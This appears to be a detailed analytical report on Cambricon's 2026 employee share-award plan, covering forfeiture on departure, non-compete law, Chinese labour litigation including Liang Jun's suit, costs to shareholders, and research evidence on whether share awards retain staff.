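The table below compares Cambricon's plan with the three other schemes whose main terms are known. The InnoLight row describes its fourth plan, which has 734 recipients.

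| Company | Who is covered | Discount to the market price | Waiting period | Source of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambricon | 85.3% of staff | 35% on the day of the grant | 12 to 36 months for newcomers, 24 to 36 for others | New shares |
| AMEC | About 97% of staff | 36.5% on the day of the grant | 12 to 48 months | New shares |
| InnoLight | 734 people at the first vesting | About 50% when announced | 12 to 48 months, with 60% in the last two instalments | New shares |
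| CXMT | Employees to be named later | Depends on later terms | At least 36 months after listing, then up to ten years | Half of the founder's own award |

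## What happens to the shares when an engineer leaves

According to the 2026 plan summary from 寒武纪 (Cambricon), an engineer who leaves keeps the shares she has already bought but nearly always loses the rest of her award. Her reason for leaving rarely matters.

| How the job ends | What happens to unvested shares |
|---|---|
| Resignation | Lapse |
| Redundancy | Lapse |
| Contract expires and is not renewed | Lapse |
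| Both sides agree to end the contract | Lapse |
| Dismissal for personal fault or a serious breach of company rules | Lapse |
| Retirement | Lapse, unless she goes on working for Cambricon |
| Disability caused by the job | Stay in the plan |
| Disability with any other cause | Lapse |
| Death | Lapse |

An employee who is made redundant therefore forfeits as much as one who resigns to join a rival. She also receives no part of an instalment for the months she has worked towards it.

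An engineer can lose shares even after meeting every other condition, because she must still be employed on the day Cambricon releases them. If Cambricon waited until August 2028, the end of the window for releasing the newcomers' first instalment, and made an engineer redundant that July, she would lose shares it could have released eleven months earlier.

Cambricon makes narrow exceptions for retirement and disability. A retired employee keeps her award if Cambricon rehires her or she works for it in another capacity, provided she protects its secrets and does it no harm. An employee disabled by her work also keeps her award, and the board may waive the requirement for a good performance rating. In both cases, the award still depends on Cambricon's revenue.

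If a Cambricon employee dies, even in an accident at work, her family loses her unvested shares, although she would have kept them if the same accident had disabled her. The company can also require her heirs to use her estate to pay any income tax still due on her vested shares.

Other employees who leave must first pay any tax they have put off on their awards, even if the 36 months that the tax rules allow are not up. An employee who had put off the tax on an average award from July 2026 would owe about 2.2 million yuan. She could sell shares to raise the money, but only at whatever price they fetched at the time.

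In May 2025, the board of Cambricon (寒武纪) cancelled the unvested shares of 54 people who had left since the first grant under its 2023 plan. It also cancelled those of one person who had stayed but become a company supervisor, which made them ineligible.

### What counts as personal fault

Cambricon defines personal fault broadly. The definition includes breaking an employment, confidentiality, non-compete or similar agreement with the company or its affiliates. It also includes breaking the law of the country where the employee lives, if this leads to an official penalty, detention, a criminal offence or another serious problem that affects her work. The list is open-ended, so Cambricon could argue that other conduct also counts.

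Engineers who leave through no fault of their own also lose their unvested shares, so fault matters most for people who are still employed. Cambricon can cancel the award of an employee who seriously harms the company by leaking secrets, neglecting her duties or breaking company rules. The pay committee must review the decision and the board must approve it. In serious cases, Cambricon can also sue for its losses. An employee who changes jobs within the company ordinarily keeps her award, but she loses it if the move follows from incompetence or misconduct harmful to the company.

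An engineer who leaves is much less likely to lose shares that have vested. The plan's rule on returning gains after false filings does not cover someone who later joins a competitor. According to the Chambers guide, employers outside the financial sector seldom win claims to recover incentive pay, and Chinese courts want proof that the employee's own conduct directly caused the violation or loss.

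### How non-compete agreements add to the hold

A non-compete agreement bars an employee from working for competitors for a period after she leaves. Cambricon's share plan does not impose one, but it penalises an employee who breaches one she has signed. According to Cambricon's annual report, its directors and senior managers have also promised not to invest in or work for competitors while in office without the company's written consent.

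A rival can compensate an engineer for the unvested shares she loses by leaving, with a signing bonus or an award of its own, but it cannot buy her out of a non-compete unless her old employer agrees. Under a 2020 interpretation by China's Supreme People's Court, an employee who has paid the agreed penalty for breaching a non-compete must still observe it if the employer insists. The non-compete keeps her from joining direct competitors, which are usually the employers most willing to replace her shares.

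China's Labour Contract Law limits non-compete agreements to senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality. They can last at most two years after the job ends, and the employer must pay compensation every month. If the agreement doesn't specify an amount, an employee who has complied with it can claim 30% of her average monthly pay over her last year, or the local minimum wage if that is higher. If the employer fails to pay for three months, she can ask a court to end the agreement.

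An engineer earning 649,500 yuan a year, the average salary advertised for chiplet work, would receive about 16,200 yuan a month at the 30% rate. If she found no other work for two years, she would be about 909,000 yuan worse off than if she had kept her salary. At a share price of 970 yuan, the average 2026 award to Cambricon employees outside the executive group would bring a gain of about 854,000 yuan, slightly less than that loss. Most engineers could find some work outside their employer's field, so the actual loss would usually be smaller.

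The employer would pay her about 390,000 yuan over the two years, so it has a reason to release people whose departure would do little damage. It can release them at any time, but they can then claim three more months' compensation.

A company with a broad share plan may not be able to bind every recipient with a non-compete. Under a further Supreme People's Court interpretation, in force since September 2025, a non-compete has no effect on an employee who never had access to trade secrets or similar confidential information. Its scope must also match the secrets the employee knows. An architect who designed Cambricon's next chip would find it hard to escape a non-compete, but an office administrator in the same share plan might do so easily.

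### Labour case or contract case

Chinese courts disagree about whether a dispute over an employee's shares falls under labour law or contract law. In December 2023, the Supreme People's Court published a draft rule that would have largely settled this. If an employer granted shares as pay for work, a claim for the shares or for compensation would have been a labour dispute. Disputes over shareholder rights, such as voting, would have stayed outside labour law.

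The court dropped the rule from the final version, which took effect on 1 September 2025, because the question was still too contentious. Chambers reports that courts are nonetheless accepting more of these cases as labour disputes, and that this has become common in Beijing, where Cambricon is based. The same guide also says that courts often treat disputes over forfeited or repurchased shares as contract disputes. An employee therefore cannot be sure whether a court will treat her case as a labour dispute or a contract dispute.

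Whether a dispute over the shares is treated as a labour case or a contract case affects both the cost and the deadline. Labour arbitration is free, and a labour case that goes on to court costs 10 yuan to file. The fee for a contract case rises with the sum claimed and comes to 13,800 yuan for a claim of 1 million yuan, though the loser normally bears it. The deadline for a labour claim is generally one year from when the employee learns of the harm, compared with three years for a contract claim. An employee who takes more than a year to file a contract case could therefore miss the deadline if the court treats it as a labour case.

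Labour law also gives her more ways to attack the forfeiture rule. Employers must consult staff or their representatives on rules that affect pay, and a court hearing a labour dispute may refuse to enforce rules if the employer skipped this step. Cambricon posted the recipients' names inside the company for ten days, but that serves a different purpose from consultation. In a contract case, the court is likely to concentrate on what the two sides signed, and every recipient at Cambricon signs a grant agreement with the company.

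Under Cambricon's plan, the company and the employee first try to settle disputes through negotiation or through mediation by the pay committee, which also drafts the share plans. If they have not settled after 60 days, either side can sue in the court where the company is based.

Whichever law applies, courts generally accept that a company can cancel unvested shares when an employee leaves, provided the plan or agreement clearly allows it. They are stricter about cash bonuses. In a guiding case that Fang Yue brought against MetLife's Chinese insurance joint venture, the employee handbook denied a year-end bonus to anyone who left before the payment date. Under the approach in that case, an employee should still receive the bonus if she did not resign and was not at fault, she had completed the year's work, and the employer cannot prove that she failed to meet the bonus criteria. Courts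 also frequently reject clauses that cancel deferred bonuses merely because someone resigned or did not renew a contract.

Employers have a legal reason to prefer shares to deferred cash. If Cambricon makes an engineer redundant in December, the engineer has a reasonable claim to that year's bonus but a much weaker one to unvested shares worth many times more.

### Liang Jun's claim for 4.287 billion yuan

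Liang Jun, who had worked for Huawei's chip unit, was Cambricon's chief technology officer from 2017 until early 2022. He indirectly held 11.5 million of its shares through an employee shareholding platform. *Cambricon’s Ex-CTO Sues Chinese AI Chipmaker for USD604 Million in Stock Dispute* (Liu, 2025) reports Liang's claim that Cambricon forced him to resign by failing to provide the working conditions in his contract. He also says that it refused to process the sale of his shares when they became eligible for sale in January 2024.

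Cambricon replies that he left because of differences with the company. Under the shareholding plan he signed, the company buys back the shares of anyone who resigns during the lock-up period, and Cambricon says he refused to comply. He had already lost two lawsuits over the same clause. The platform's managing entities sued him in 2023 to enforce the buyback, and that case was still awaiting judgment in November 2025.

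The notice of the new suit from 寒武纪 shows how Liang arrived at his figure:

11,523,184 shares × 372 yuan = 4,286,624,448 yuan

The price of 372 yuan was the shares' highest between 2 January 2024 and the filing of his claim. The sum is a generous estimate of his loss at that time, because few sellers sell at the peak and the calculation does not subtract what he paid for his interest. But Cambricon's shares kept rising, and the same number of shares would have been worth about 15.5 billion yuan at the closing price on 3 November 2025.

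The court accepted the suit as a labour dispute, which Chambers describes as the practice in Beijing. Under the standard fee scale, a contract claim of this size would have cost about 21.5 million yuan to file, compared with 10 yuan for a labour case. 寒武纪's annual report, published in March 2026, listed the suit and reported no further progress.

Liang also had a non-compete agreement. When he left, Cambricon said that it would bind him for two years, according to a Yicai report carried by ijiwei. It would have barred him from working for a competitor until about early 2024, which is also when he says he became entitled to sell his stake.

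Liang's case is an imperfect guide for people in the 2026 grant. He already had an interest in the shares, and Cambricon wants to take it back at a price set by the plan. An engineer with unvested Type II shares owns nothing yet, so Cambricon only has to let her award lapse. The argument that Liang did not truly choose to resign would also help her less, because Cambricon's current plan also cancels the shares of people it makes redundant.

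### Two smaller disputes

Less is known about two other disputes, and accounts of both are unconfirmed. In one, the social media company Xiaohongshu reportedly dismissed an employee shortly before some options were due to vest. The employee received about 850,000 yuan, including about 661,500 for the options.

If that account is right, forfeiture has limits when the employer causes the condition to fail. China's Civil Code treats a condition as met if one side improperly prevents it from being met for that side's own benefit. An employee dismissed without good cause a few weeks before vesting could use this argument, but it would be much harder to apply to genuine redundancies two years before vesting.

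In the other dispute, Song Tao, a co-founder of the robot maker Dobot, is reportedly contesting a promised stake of 3.8%. Such disputes often depend on whether the company made a binding grant. A listed company has to publish its share plans, so employees can prove what it offered. Private companies have more freedom over what they publish, and an early employee's claim may rest on a contract or a few messages.

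### The arguments over forfeiture

Companies argue that an unvested award is payment for staying. The employee has paid nothing for it, and shareholders accepted dilution in return for several more years of her work. If she could resign and keep the shares, the award would give her no reason to stay. Cambricon adds that chip companies need long-term incentives because they depend heavily on their researchers, whose work takes years to show results. A single rule for nearly all leavers also spares the company disputes over whether someone resigned or was forced out.

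Employees argue that they have already done much of the work the awards pay for. Cambricon describes the awards as a supplement to existing pay, which supports the view that an engineer earns them gradually, like a salary. The employer controls many of the conditions, since it rates her performance, decides whether to renew her contract and chooses when to release each instalment. It also benefits when she leaves, because cancelled awards reduce its accounting expense and the number of new shares it issues.

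The companies' argument is convincing for resignations but weak for redundancies, because the threat of losing shares cannot persuade an engineer to stay in a job that her employer has abolished. Taking shares from engineers who are laid off may even make the award less effective, since an engineer who expects job cuts has less reason to turn down an outside offer to keep shares she may lose anyway.

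A company could treat engineers it makes redundant better and still penalise resignation. According to Chambers, what people keep under Chinese plans commonly depends on when and why they leave, and some plans let part of the award vest in proportion to time served. Under Cambricon's plan, an engineer made redundant after 18 months receives nothing. Suppose she had 4,000 shares, half due after 24 months and half after 36. If they vested in proportion to time served, she would keep three quarters of the first half and half of the second, or 2,500 shares. At a market price of 1,000 yuan, she would gain 625,000 yuan if Cambricon met its revenue targets.

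## What the awards cost shareholders

Shareholders pay for the awards that employees do not forfeit. The cost of Cambricon's 2026 plan can be expressed as 0.80% of the company, as a 2 billion yuan charge against profit, or as the 1.6 billion yuan discount employees would have received if they had bought their shares on the grant date. Adding these figures would count the same cost more than once.

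### Dilution

If all 5 million shares vest and Cambricon issues new shares for them, an investor who owned 1% of the company will own about 0.992%. Her share of the votes and her claim on future profits will shrink in the same proportion.

Her loss in value is smaller, because employees pay for their shares. If all 4 million shares granted in August vest, Cambricon will receive 3 billion yuan. At the grant-day price of 1,156 yuan, that would buy back about 2.6 million shares. The remaining 1.4 million are 0.22% of the company, compared with 0.64% for the whole August grant.

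The older awards cost shareholders much more, because employees pay only 49.40 yuan a share. On the same calculation, the roughly 6.5 million shares still unvested come to about 1% of the company. Cambricon's quarterly accounts show a similar dilution. Its earnings per share for the third quarter of 2026 were 2.23 yuan, or 2.21 yuan after allowing for shares that awards and similar rights could add, according to IT之家.

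### The charge against profit

In July, Cambricon (寒武纪) estimated the cost of its August awards, and it valued them formally on the day of the grant. The formal value in its grant notice was 2.02 billion yuan, about 5.5% above the July estimate, mainly because the share price had risen. The table compares both figures with the company's 2025 net profit of 2.059 billion yuan (陳, 2026).

| Year | July estimate (million yuan) | August valuation (million yuan) | August figure as a percentage of 2025 net profit |
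|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 318 | 332 | 16% |
| 2027 | 806 | 852 | 41% |
| 2028 | 592 | 627 | 30% |
| 2029 | 197 | 210 | 10% |
| Total | 1,914 | 2,020 | |

The charge peaks in 2027 because Cambricon spreads the value of each instalment over its own waiting period, and because 2026 includes only four and a half months of the plan. For example, an engineer might be awarded 4,000 shares, half due after two years and half after three. With the August inputs, the pricing formula values the first half at about 495 yuan a share and the second at about 520. Cambricon therefore charges 495,000 yuan a year over two years for the first half and 347,000 a year over three years for the second, so only the second charge remains in the third year.

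The 2027 charge equals 41% of Cambricon's 2025 profit, but 2025 was the company's first profitable year, and profit has grown quickly since. The charge is 23% of the 3.715 billion yuan Cambricon earned in the first nine months of 2026. It is still large compared with research and development spending, which was 523 million yuan in the third quarter, or about 2.1 billion a year at that rate.

Cambricon pays no cash when it records the charge for share awards. It adds the same amount to its capital reserve, which is part of shareholders' equity, so the charge reduces profit but not total equity. Cambricon treats the charge as an ordinary recurring cost, which is sensible for a company that makes awards regularly.

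Saving cash helps Cambricon, whose operations spent 84 million yuan more than they brought in during the third quarter. On 24 July, four days before adopting the share plan, the board moved 1.31 billion yuan out of the salary budgets of two development projects funded with money raised from investors. Most of it went to equipment and the rest to trial production, according to Cambricon's board resolution. Cambricon can pay those salaries from other funds, so the change is not evidence that shares replaced pay.

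The 2.02 billion yuan total covers only the August awards. Cambricon will value the million reserved shares when it grants them. The total would have been roughly 200 million yuan higher under the same formula if Cambricon had chosen the lowest grant price it could, 673.04 yuan.

### The discount when employees buy

Cambricon fixes the accounting value of each award on the day of the grant and does not update it when the share price moves. The actual cost to shareholders is the difference between what Cambricon could have sold the shares for in the market when employees buy them and what employees pay. This is also the employees' gain before tax.

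| Share price when employees buy (yuan) | Market value of 4 million shares (billion yuan) | Employees pay (billion yuan) | Shareholders give up (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 2.80 | 0, because nobody buys | 0 |
| 791.93, during trading on 3 November | 3.17 | 3.00 | 0.17 |
| 970, close on 24 November | 3.88 | 3.00 | 0.88 |
| 1,156, close on the grant date | 4.62 | 3.00 | 1.62 |
| 1,620, the June peak given by Zheng | 6.48 | 3.00 | 3.48 |

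If employees meet every condition, the accounting charge is about 2.02 billion yuan in every row. The company records this charge even at a share price of 700 yuan, when the awards are worthless, because the engineers have done the work the awards were meant to pay for. Above about 1,255 yuan a share, shareholders give up more than the accounting charge.

This discount can become large, as it did for the shares that 124 employees collected in August 2026. 每日经济新闻's *寒武纪56.1万股股权激励股份将于8月20日上市流通 124名员工人均股票价值557.15万元* (2026) put the market value of those shares, fewer than 600,000 in all, at 690 million yuan. The employees paid about 30 million, so shareholders gave up roughly 660 million. At the same market price, the 4 million shares in the new plan would cost shareholders only about two and a half times as much.

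Much of the new plan's cost comes from the discount. Even if the share price stayed at 1,156 yuan, shareholders would give up 1.62 billion yuan. They would give up more only if the price rose, and they would then gain far more on their own shares. Cambricon also gets several years of work from engineers it might otherwise have had to pay more in cash.

### New shares, repurchased shares and a founder's shares

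The source of the shares determines who bears the cost. An engineer who buys 1,000 shares at 750 yuan each when the market price is 970 yuan gains 220,000 yuan.

If Cambricon issues new shares, it receives 750,000 yuan in cash. Existing owners bear the 220,000 yuan cost through dilution, in proportion to their holdings.

If Cambricon buys the shares in the market that day, it spends 970,000 yuan and gets 750,000 back. The number of shares in investors' hands does not change, so nobody's percentage falls, but the company has 220,000 yuan less in cash. The same owners bear the same cost as when it issues new shares. The choice between issuing and buying matters more for the company's cash balance. Issuing all 4 million shares brings in 3 billion yuan, while buying them at 970 yuan each uses 880 million after employees have paid.

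A company can also buy shares well before employees need them. This protects it if the price rises, but if the price falls below the grant price, it is left with shares that employees no longer want and that are worth less than it paid. Cambricon did this on a tiny scale in a buyback that ended in July 2025, buying 36,600 shares for 20 million yuan, an average of 548.13 yuan each. Employees later paid 49.40 yuan per share, less than a tenth of what the company had spent.

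Cambricon's 2026 plan summary listed those 36,600 shares as a possible source for the new awards (寒武纪). By 17 August, the company had used all of them for the 124 employees, together with 561,039 new shares, according to its notice of the results (寒武纪). The 2026 awards will therefore come entirely from new shares unless the company buys back more.

The CXMT founder's pledge involves no new shares, so Zhu Yiming gives up the value of shares he already owns. But he received them as an award, which probably diluted the company's earlier owners at the time. CXMT may also have to record an expense, since accounting rules generally treat shares that a major owner gives to staff for their work as pay from the company.

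### A profit test that leaves out the awards

The profit targets for Cambricon's eight senior recipients exclude share-based payment expense, so the 852 million yuan charge in 2027 will not make the targets harder to meet.

There are good reasons to leave the charge out of the profit test. Its size depends on the share price and the volatility of a chip index on one day in August 2026, neither of which reflects how well the executives run the company in 2027. Including it would also make the calculation circular, because the charge depends on how many shares Cambricon expects to vest, which depends partly on whether the executives meet the test. Executives would also have a reason to give engineers fewer of the reserved shares, because each grant would reduce their own awards.

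But the awards are pay, and shareholders bear the cost. Executives judged on profit before the expense of share awards can improve their results by paying staff in shares instead of cash. If Cambricon replaced 100 million yuan of salaries with awards of equal value, the profit used in the test would rise by 100 million yuan before tax, but shareholders would be no better off. Three of the eight executives also sit on the board, which decides who receives the reserved shares.

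However, Cambricon also applies the exclusion to 2025, the base year, which makes it less generous. The 2027 target is four times the base, so each yuan of expense left out of the 2025 figure raises the target by four yuan. The exclusion therefore makes the 2027 test easier only if that year's expense is more than four times that of 2025. The new plan alone accounts for 852 million yuan of expense in 2027. Unless older awards add much to that, the exclusion makes the test harder if the 2025 expense was above about 213 million yuan. For 2028, when the target is six times the base, the threshold is about 105 million yuan.

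The objection about replacing salaries still holds after this calculation, because the 2025 base is already fixed and any pay the executives move into shares from now on helps them. Shareholders have some protection, since Cambricon needs their approval for another plan before it can award more than the 5 million shares.

### The vote on 17 August

Cambricon's shareholders passed three separate resolutions approving the plan, the rules for assessing employees and the board's powers to run the plan. The company published the detailed results the next day in announcement 2026-029.

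Only investors who owned shares in Cambricon (寒武纪) at the close on 11 August could vote. The company's meeting papers limited speakers to five minutes each. Wang Xiuli, an independent director, had invited all shareholders to let her vote on their behalf on the 2023 plan, but she did not do so for this one.

Chen Tianshi, the chairman, owns 28.32% of the company and bears more of the cost than any other shareholder. His part of the 1.62 billion yuan discount at the grant-day price would be about 460 million yuan. He voted for the plan as a director in July, although he receives nothing under it. His support is better evidence that the terms are reasonable than the pay committee's approval of its own draft. However, as general manager, he also has an interest in keeping staff content.

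The lack of objections to the list of recipients posted inside the company doesn't show what investors thought. According to 經濟通, one investor complained publicly in October that Cambricon's shares had fallen 25% since the start of the year, to far below the price of an earlier share sale, and asked whether false rumours were to blame. Cambricon replied that the economy, government policy and market conditions all affect the share price.

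The 25% fall appears not to be adjusted for the free shares Cambricon issued in 2026. An investor who began the year with 10 shares had 14.9 after that issue, so her holding would have been worth about 12% more even with the quoted price down 25%.

Changes in the share price affect investors far more than the awards do. Between the August grant and 24 November, Cambricon's share price fell from 1,156 to 970 yuan, and the company lost about 117 billion yuan in market value. The same fall reduced what the August awards cost shareholders by about 0.74 billion yuan.

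## Whether share awards keep employees: the evidence

寒武纪 (Cambricon) says in its summary of the 2026 plan that one purpose is to attract and keep talented people. Most research on whether share awards do this comes from the United States. It shows fairly convincingly that employees put off resigning until their awards vest, but many then leave.

### Why companies give shares to ordinary staff

An engineer who resigns gives up her unvested shares, so a rival has to offer enough to replace them. Deferred cash would have the same effect without exposing her to the share price. In *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?* (2004), Oyer and Schaefer therefore asked why a company would use shares at all.

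One reason to use share awards instead of cash is that share prices and outside offers may rise and fall together. Suppose an employer promises an engineer 1 million yuan in cash if she stays for three years. In a boom, rivals may offer her enough to outweigh it. In a slump, the employer still owes the full sum even though few companies are hiring. A share award with the same initial value would be worth more in the boom, when she has most reason to leave, and less in the slump. Oyer and Schaefer calculated that options could be cheaper than constantly adjusting pay if market salaries for middle managers moved by $5,000 to $20,000 within a few years.

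This argument only partly fits Cambricon. Enthusiasm for AI raises both its share price and the demand for its engineers. But Alibaba and Baidu also make AI chips, and their other businesses can pay for recruitment when chip shares fall.

Shares can also be a cheap way to pay employees who expect the share price to rise. In Oyer and Schaefer's calculations, a somewhat cautious employee who expected a rise of about 25% a year would prefer the typical package of salary and options to a cash salary that cost her employer the same. *Employee Stock Options* (Chen, 2025), a research review for a Swedish government agency, reports that American companies grant more options after their shares have done well, and also when their executives are selling shares. Employees may then be accepting shares that better-informed people consider overpriced. Cambricon's plan also followed a steep rise in its share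 price, although the 35% discount gives its staff some protection against a fall.

Share awards may also keep employees from following colleagues who leave. When one hard-to-replace engineer leaves, the company's prospects worsen and others may follow. *Worker Runs* (Hoffmann and Vladimirov, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show how companies can reduce this risk with pay that rises for remaining employees when others leave, such as a bonus pool or vesting shares.

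Under Cambricon's awards, engineers who stay would gain little when others leave. Each engineer has a fixed number of shares, and if a tenth of the August grant lapsed, the company would avoid issuing shares equal to only 0.06% of its total. The departures might easily lower the share price by more than that, reducing the value of the remaining engineers' awards. The CXMT founder's pledge is closer to the model, because a fixed pool leaves more for each person if fewer people share it.

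### Why shares do little to increase effort

An ordinary engineer at a listed company gains little from her shares by working harder, though companies often say that shares motivate staff to do so. Cambricon granted its average employee outside the executive group about 3,880 of its 628 million shares. If her work made the company worth 1 million yuan more, her award would gain about 6 yuan.

Economists express the problem with a formula for the share of the company that an employee should own if the aim is to motivate her:

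b = v² ÷ (v² + φcσ²)

Here b is her share of the company, v is how much an extra unit of effort adds to its value, φ is how much she dislikes risk, c is how quickly extra effort becomes harder, and σ² is how much the company's value varies for reasons outside her control. At a large company v is tiny compared with σ. An award therefore exposes her to a lot of luck and rewards very little of her own work, so the best value of b is close to zero.

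To test the motivation theory, Oyer and Schaefer took the options that companies had given middle managers and calculated how productive the extra effort would have to be to justify them. At one company with fewer than 50 employees, each manager would have to produce an extra $10,200 a year through effort so slight that $2.60 would compensate for it. At one with more than 10,000, the figures were $63,500 and about two cents. The risk of holding the options was equivalent to a cost of $22,600 a year for each manager at the larger company. If an employer could get such valuable effort so cheaply, it could surely find a less wasteful way to reward it, such as a bonus based on a supervisor's judgement. In an earlier draft, Oyer and Schaefer (2001) concluded that in companies with about ten or more workers, options had trivial effects on the effort of anyone below the top executives.

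The formula may be incomplete. Chen describes work, such as aircraft assembly, in which one person's mistake can ruin everyone's product. Chip design is similar, since a single undetected error can spoil a tape-out. Employees who own shares may also monitor one another or feel more like owners.

Some evidence supports these objections. Chen reports that Hochberg and Lindsey found that broad option plans at large American companies raised return on assets (profit relative to what a company owns) by 2.59 percentage points compared with others in the industry. They tried to separate the effect of the options from the companies' existing success by using employers' tendency to copy the pay practices of other local employers. The benefit was greater at smaller and faster-growing companies. Kim and Ouimet likewise found gains from broad share ownership only at companies without very large workforces.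 Cambricon, which had 1,107 employees at the end of 2025, is therefore more likely to benefit than CXMT, which had more than 19,000.

Oyer and Schaefer concluded that companies use broad plans mainly to attract and keep staff. They combined survey answers from 247 companies with data on a random sample of listed ones, and found that broad plans were more common at companies that were small, had volatile share prices or were losing cash. But they studied what companies chose to grant and did not follow the recipients, so their work does not show that the awards make employees stay.

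### Resignations before and after vesting

Successful companies grant more shares, and because people like working at them, fewer would leave even if nobody received an award. Any study of whether share awards keep employees has to account for this.

*The Option to Quit* (Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep, 2018) tracked staff turnover at individual American workplaces after companies made large option grants to ordinary employees. Annual turnover was about 2 percentage points lower in the year of the grant and in each of the next two years. In the paper's example, a company loses 20% of its staff each year and gives options to half its employees, so a 2-point fall means about a fifth fewer departures among the recipients.

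To check that the options caused the fall in turnover, the researchers looked at how the stock market performed after each grant, which companies could not have known when they made the awards. Turnover fell only where the market had performed well, which made the unvested options more valuable. If the fall had happened simply because successful companies keep their staff better, turnover should have fallen whatever the market did next. *The Option To Quit* (2014), an earlier version of the study, found a larger effect at companies that led their industries.

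In the fourth year, when the options had probably vested, turnover rose enough to cancel 87% of the reduction of the first three years. For a company with 100 employees, that would mean about six fewer departures in the first three years and five extra ones in the fourth. In the version published in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, Aldatmaz and colleagues describe the later rise as equal to the whole earlier fall. The true reversal may be larger than 87%, because some companies made a second grant that gave employees another reason to stay.

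*The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2018) studied executives who no longer had to wait for their options to vest. A new American accounting rule, adopted in 2004, would have forced companies to charge old, unvested options against profit. To avoid this, 723 companies let their executives' options vest early. On average, this shortened the wait by 19 months and let a chief executive who left keep another $0.8 million.

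A company might have let awards vest early because it was already in trouble, so comparing it with others could mislead. The researchers instead used the dates on which companies' financial years ended, which companies had set long before anyone thought of the new rule. Depending on that date, a company had to act in 2005 or had until 2006. Where early vesting was more extensive by one standard deviation, a typical difference between companies, the proportion of chief executives leaving voluntarily each year rose from 5% to 21.2%. Among a wider group of top executives, turnover rose from 8.8% to 21.3%.

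This is the best evidence that unvested awards keep people from leaving, because the executives, companies and jobs stayed the same while the cost of leaving fell. It is less useful for estimating how much awards affect engineers, since executives usually have much larger awards and many can afford to stop working.

The closest evidence for Cambricon's engineers comes from *Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options* (Gong, Zhang and Zhou, 2026), which uses records of individual employees. Chen's review lists the data as coming from US-listed Chinese firms between 1999 and 2014. The paper compares resignations shortly before and after options vested. A company's success hardly changes in those few weeks, so it cannot easily explain a sudden rise in departures.

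Resignations among option holders rose by between 88% and 239% just after vesting. If 1% of them normally resigned in a month, between 1.9% and 3.4% would resign in the month after vesting. Involuntary departures, such as dismissals, did not rise, which makes it more likely that people had been waiting for their options to vest. In an earlier summary, Gong (2018) reported that the option holders who stayed performed better than others, so the company was at least keeping useful people.

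Employees who postponed their resignation until after a vesting date stayed only three to five months longer. This estimate excludes people who gave up the idea of leaving, so it does not contradict the three-year effect that Aldatmaz and colleagues measured. Both studies suggest that awards affect when people leave more than whether they leave.

Delaying a departure can still be valuable. An extra four months might let a chip architect finish a design before handing it over, and a company may particularly want to keep people during a hiring boom. Employers can also make a new award before the old one runs out, as Cambricon and AMEC have done, but they then have to keep paying for retention.

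The American results allow a rough estimate of that cost. Suppose that 10% of the 944 people in Cambricon's August grant would otherwise leave each year. Reducing departures by one fifth would mean about 19 fewer a year, or 57 over three years. The accounting charge of 2.02 billion yuan would then be about 35 million yuan for each departure avoided or delayed. Even if the awards stopped all 283 departures over the three years, the cost would be about 7 million yuan each.

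Share awards could have a larger effect on retention at Cambricon than in the American studies because they are larger relative to pay. Cambricon estimated that its average award outside the executive group was worth 1.86 million yuan, nearly three years' pay at the average salary advertised for chiplet work. The typical grant to a middle manager in Oyer and Schaefer's survey was worth about one year's salary. Still, the plan is hard to justify by retention alone, and makes more sense if the shares also replace cash that Cambricon would otherwise have to pay its engineers.

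### Studies of Chinese listed companies

Chinese researchers have studied the effect of share awards on innovation more than their effect on resignations. 刘张发 (2024), in *核心员工股权激励提高企业创新产出*, found that share awards to core employees at A-share companies improved the quality of innovation but not the quantity, and made the workforce more stable. Companies with awards also came to employ higher proportions of researchers and of people with postgraduate degrees.

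To separate the effect of share awards from the effect of a company already thriving, 刘 matched each company that made awards with similar ones that did not, year by year, and compared how much each group changed. This removes differences that were already visible in the companies' accounts, but not hidden ones, such as a promising product that leads a company both to give out shares and to hire more researchers.

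Two of his results cast doubt on whether share awards increase innovation at Cambricon and AMEC. Awards increased innovation only when companies gave them to a moderate range of people, and plans that cover 85% or 97% of the workforce are very broad. The effect was also stronger in industries with less competition, and competition in AI chips is fierce. However, the effect was stronger at high-tech companies too.

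*股权激励能保留人才吗?* ("Can share awards retain talent?") directly examines departures from companies that announced plans between 2006 and 2013. Companies that announced several overlapping plans lost fewer recipients, both executives and others, than those that announced only one. This fits the American evidence that a single award no longer helps keep employees once it vests. But companies that can make repeated awards are probably doing well, which may itself encourage employees to stay. The study's paired comparisons and regressions can adjust only for differences that the researchers could measure.

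Studies with weaker designs report similarly favourable results. *核心技术员工激励与公司绩效* (于换军, 2018) used data from 2011 to 2016 and found better performance at ChiNext companies whose core technical staff held shares. *股权激励下核心员工对企业创新产出与创新效率的影响研究* (邹蔚, 付玉洁 and 王琼, 2024) studied 94 drug companies with share plans and found more innovation where the awards were larger. In both cases, success could have led to the awards. For example, a drug company with a promising treatment has good reason to give its researchers more shares.

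A change in the law can provide a better comparison. Jiang, Kling and colleagues (2017), in *Why do firms adopt stock options and who benefits?*, treat the Chinese rules that permitted share-based pay in 2006 as a natural experiment, because Chinese companies then adopted options much faster than American companies had. But each company could choose whether to adopt them, so the rule change alone does not make companies that did comparable with those that didn't.

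### What Cambricon's filings show

Of the 706 people in Cambricon's December 2023 grant, 650 received the first instalment in June 2025. The board had cancelled the awards of 55 others that May: 54 who had left and one who had become a company supervisor. The remaining person may have had too low a performance rating or declined to buy the shares. Five of the 129 people in the September 2024 grant had left by July 2026, according to Cambricon's vesting notice.

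| Grant | Recipients | Left | Time since the grant | Approximate departures per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 706 | 54 | 17 months | 5.4% |
| September 2024 | 129 | 5 | 22 months | 2.1% |

These rates are low, but they cannot show that the awards kept anyone without an estimate of how many of the same people would have left otherwise. Cambricon's plan and vesting notices do not give staff turnover rates for the years before the awards or for employees who received none. Even a before-and-after comparison would be hard to interpret, because Cambricon went from a loss in 2024 to a large profit in 2025.

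The second group is also unusual because it includes the six deputy general managers and the board selected the rest individually. It is also small. If its 129 members were a random sample, five departures would mean that the true proportion of leavers could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%.

In Cambricon's first group, people with smaller awards seem to have been more likely to leave. The company cancelled 346,562 shares in 2025 because of departures and weak ratings. If the first instalment was 40% of the award, as in the second grant, about 294,000 of these shares belonged to people who had left or become ineligible. That is roughly 5,300 shares each, compared with an average of 9,200 for all 706 recipients. Larger awards may have given people more reason to stay, but junior employees, who probably received less, may also change jobs more often for other reasons.

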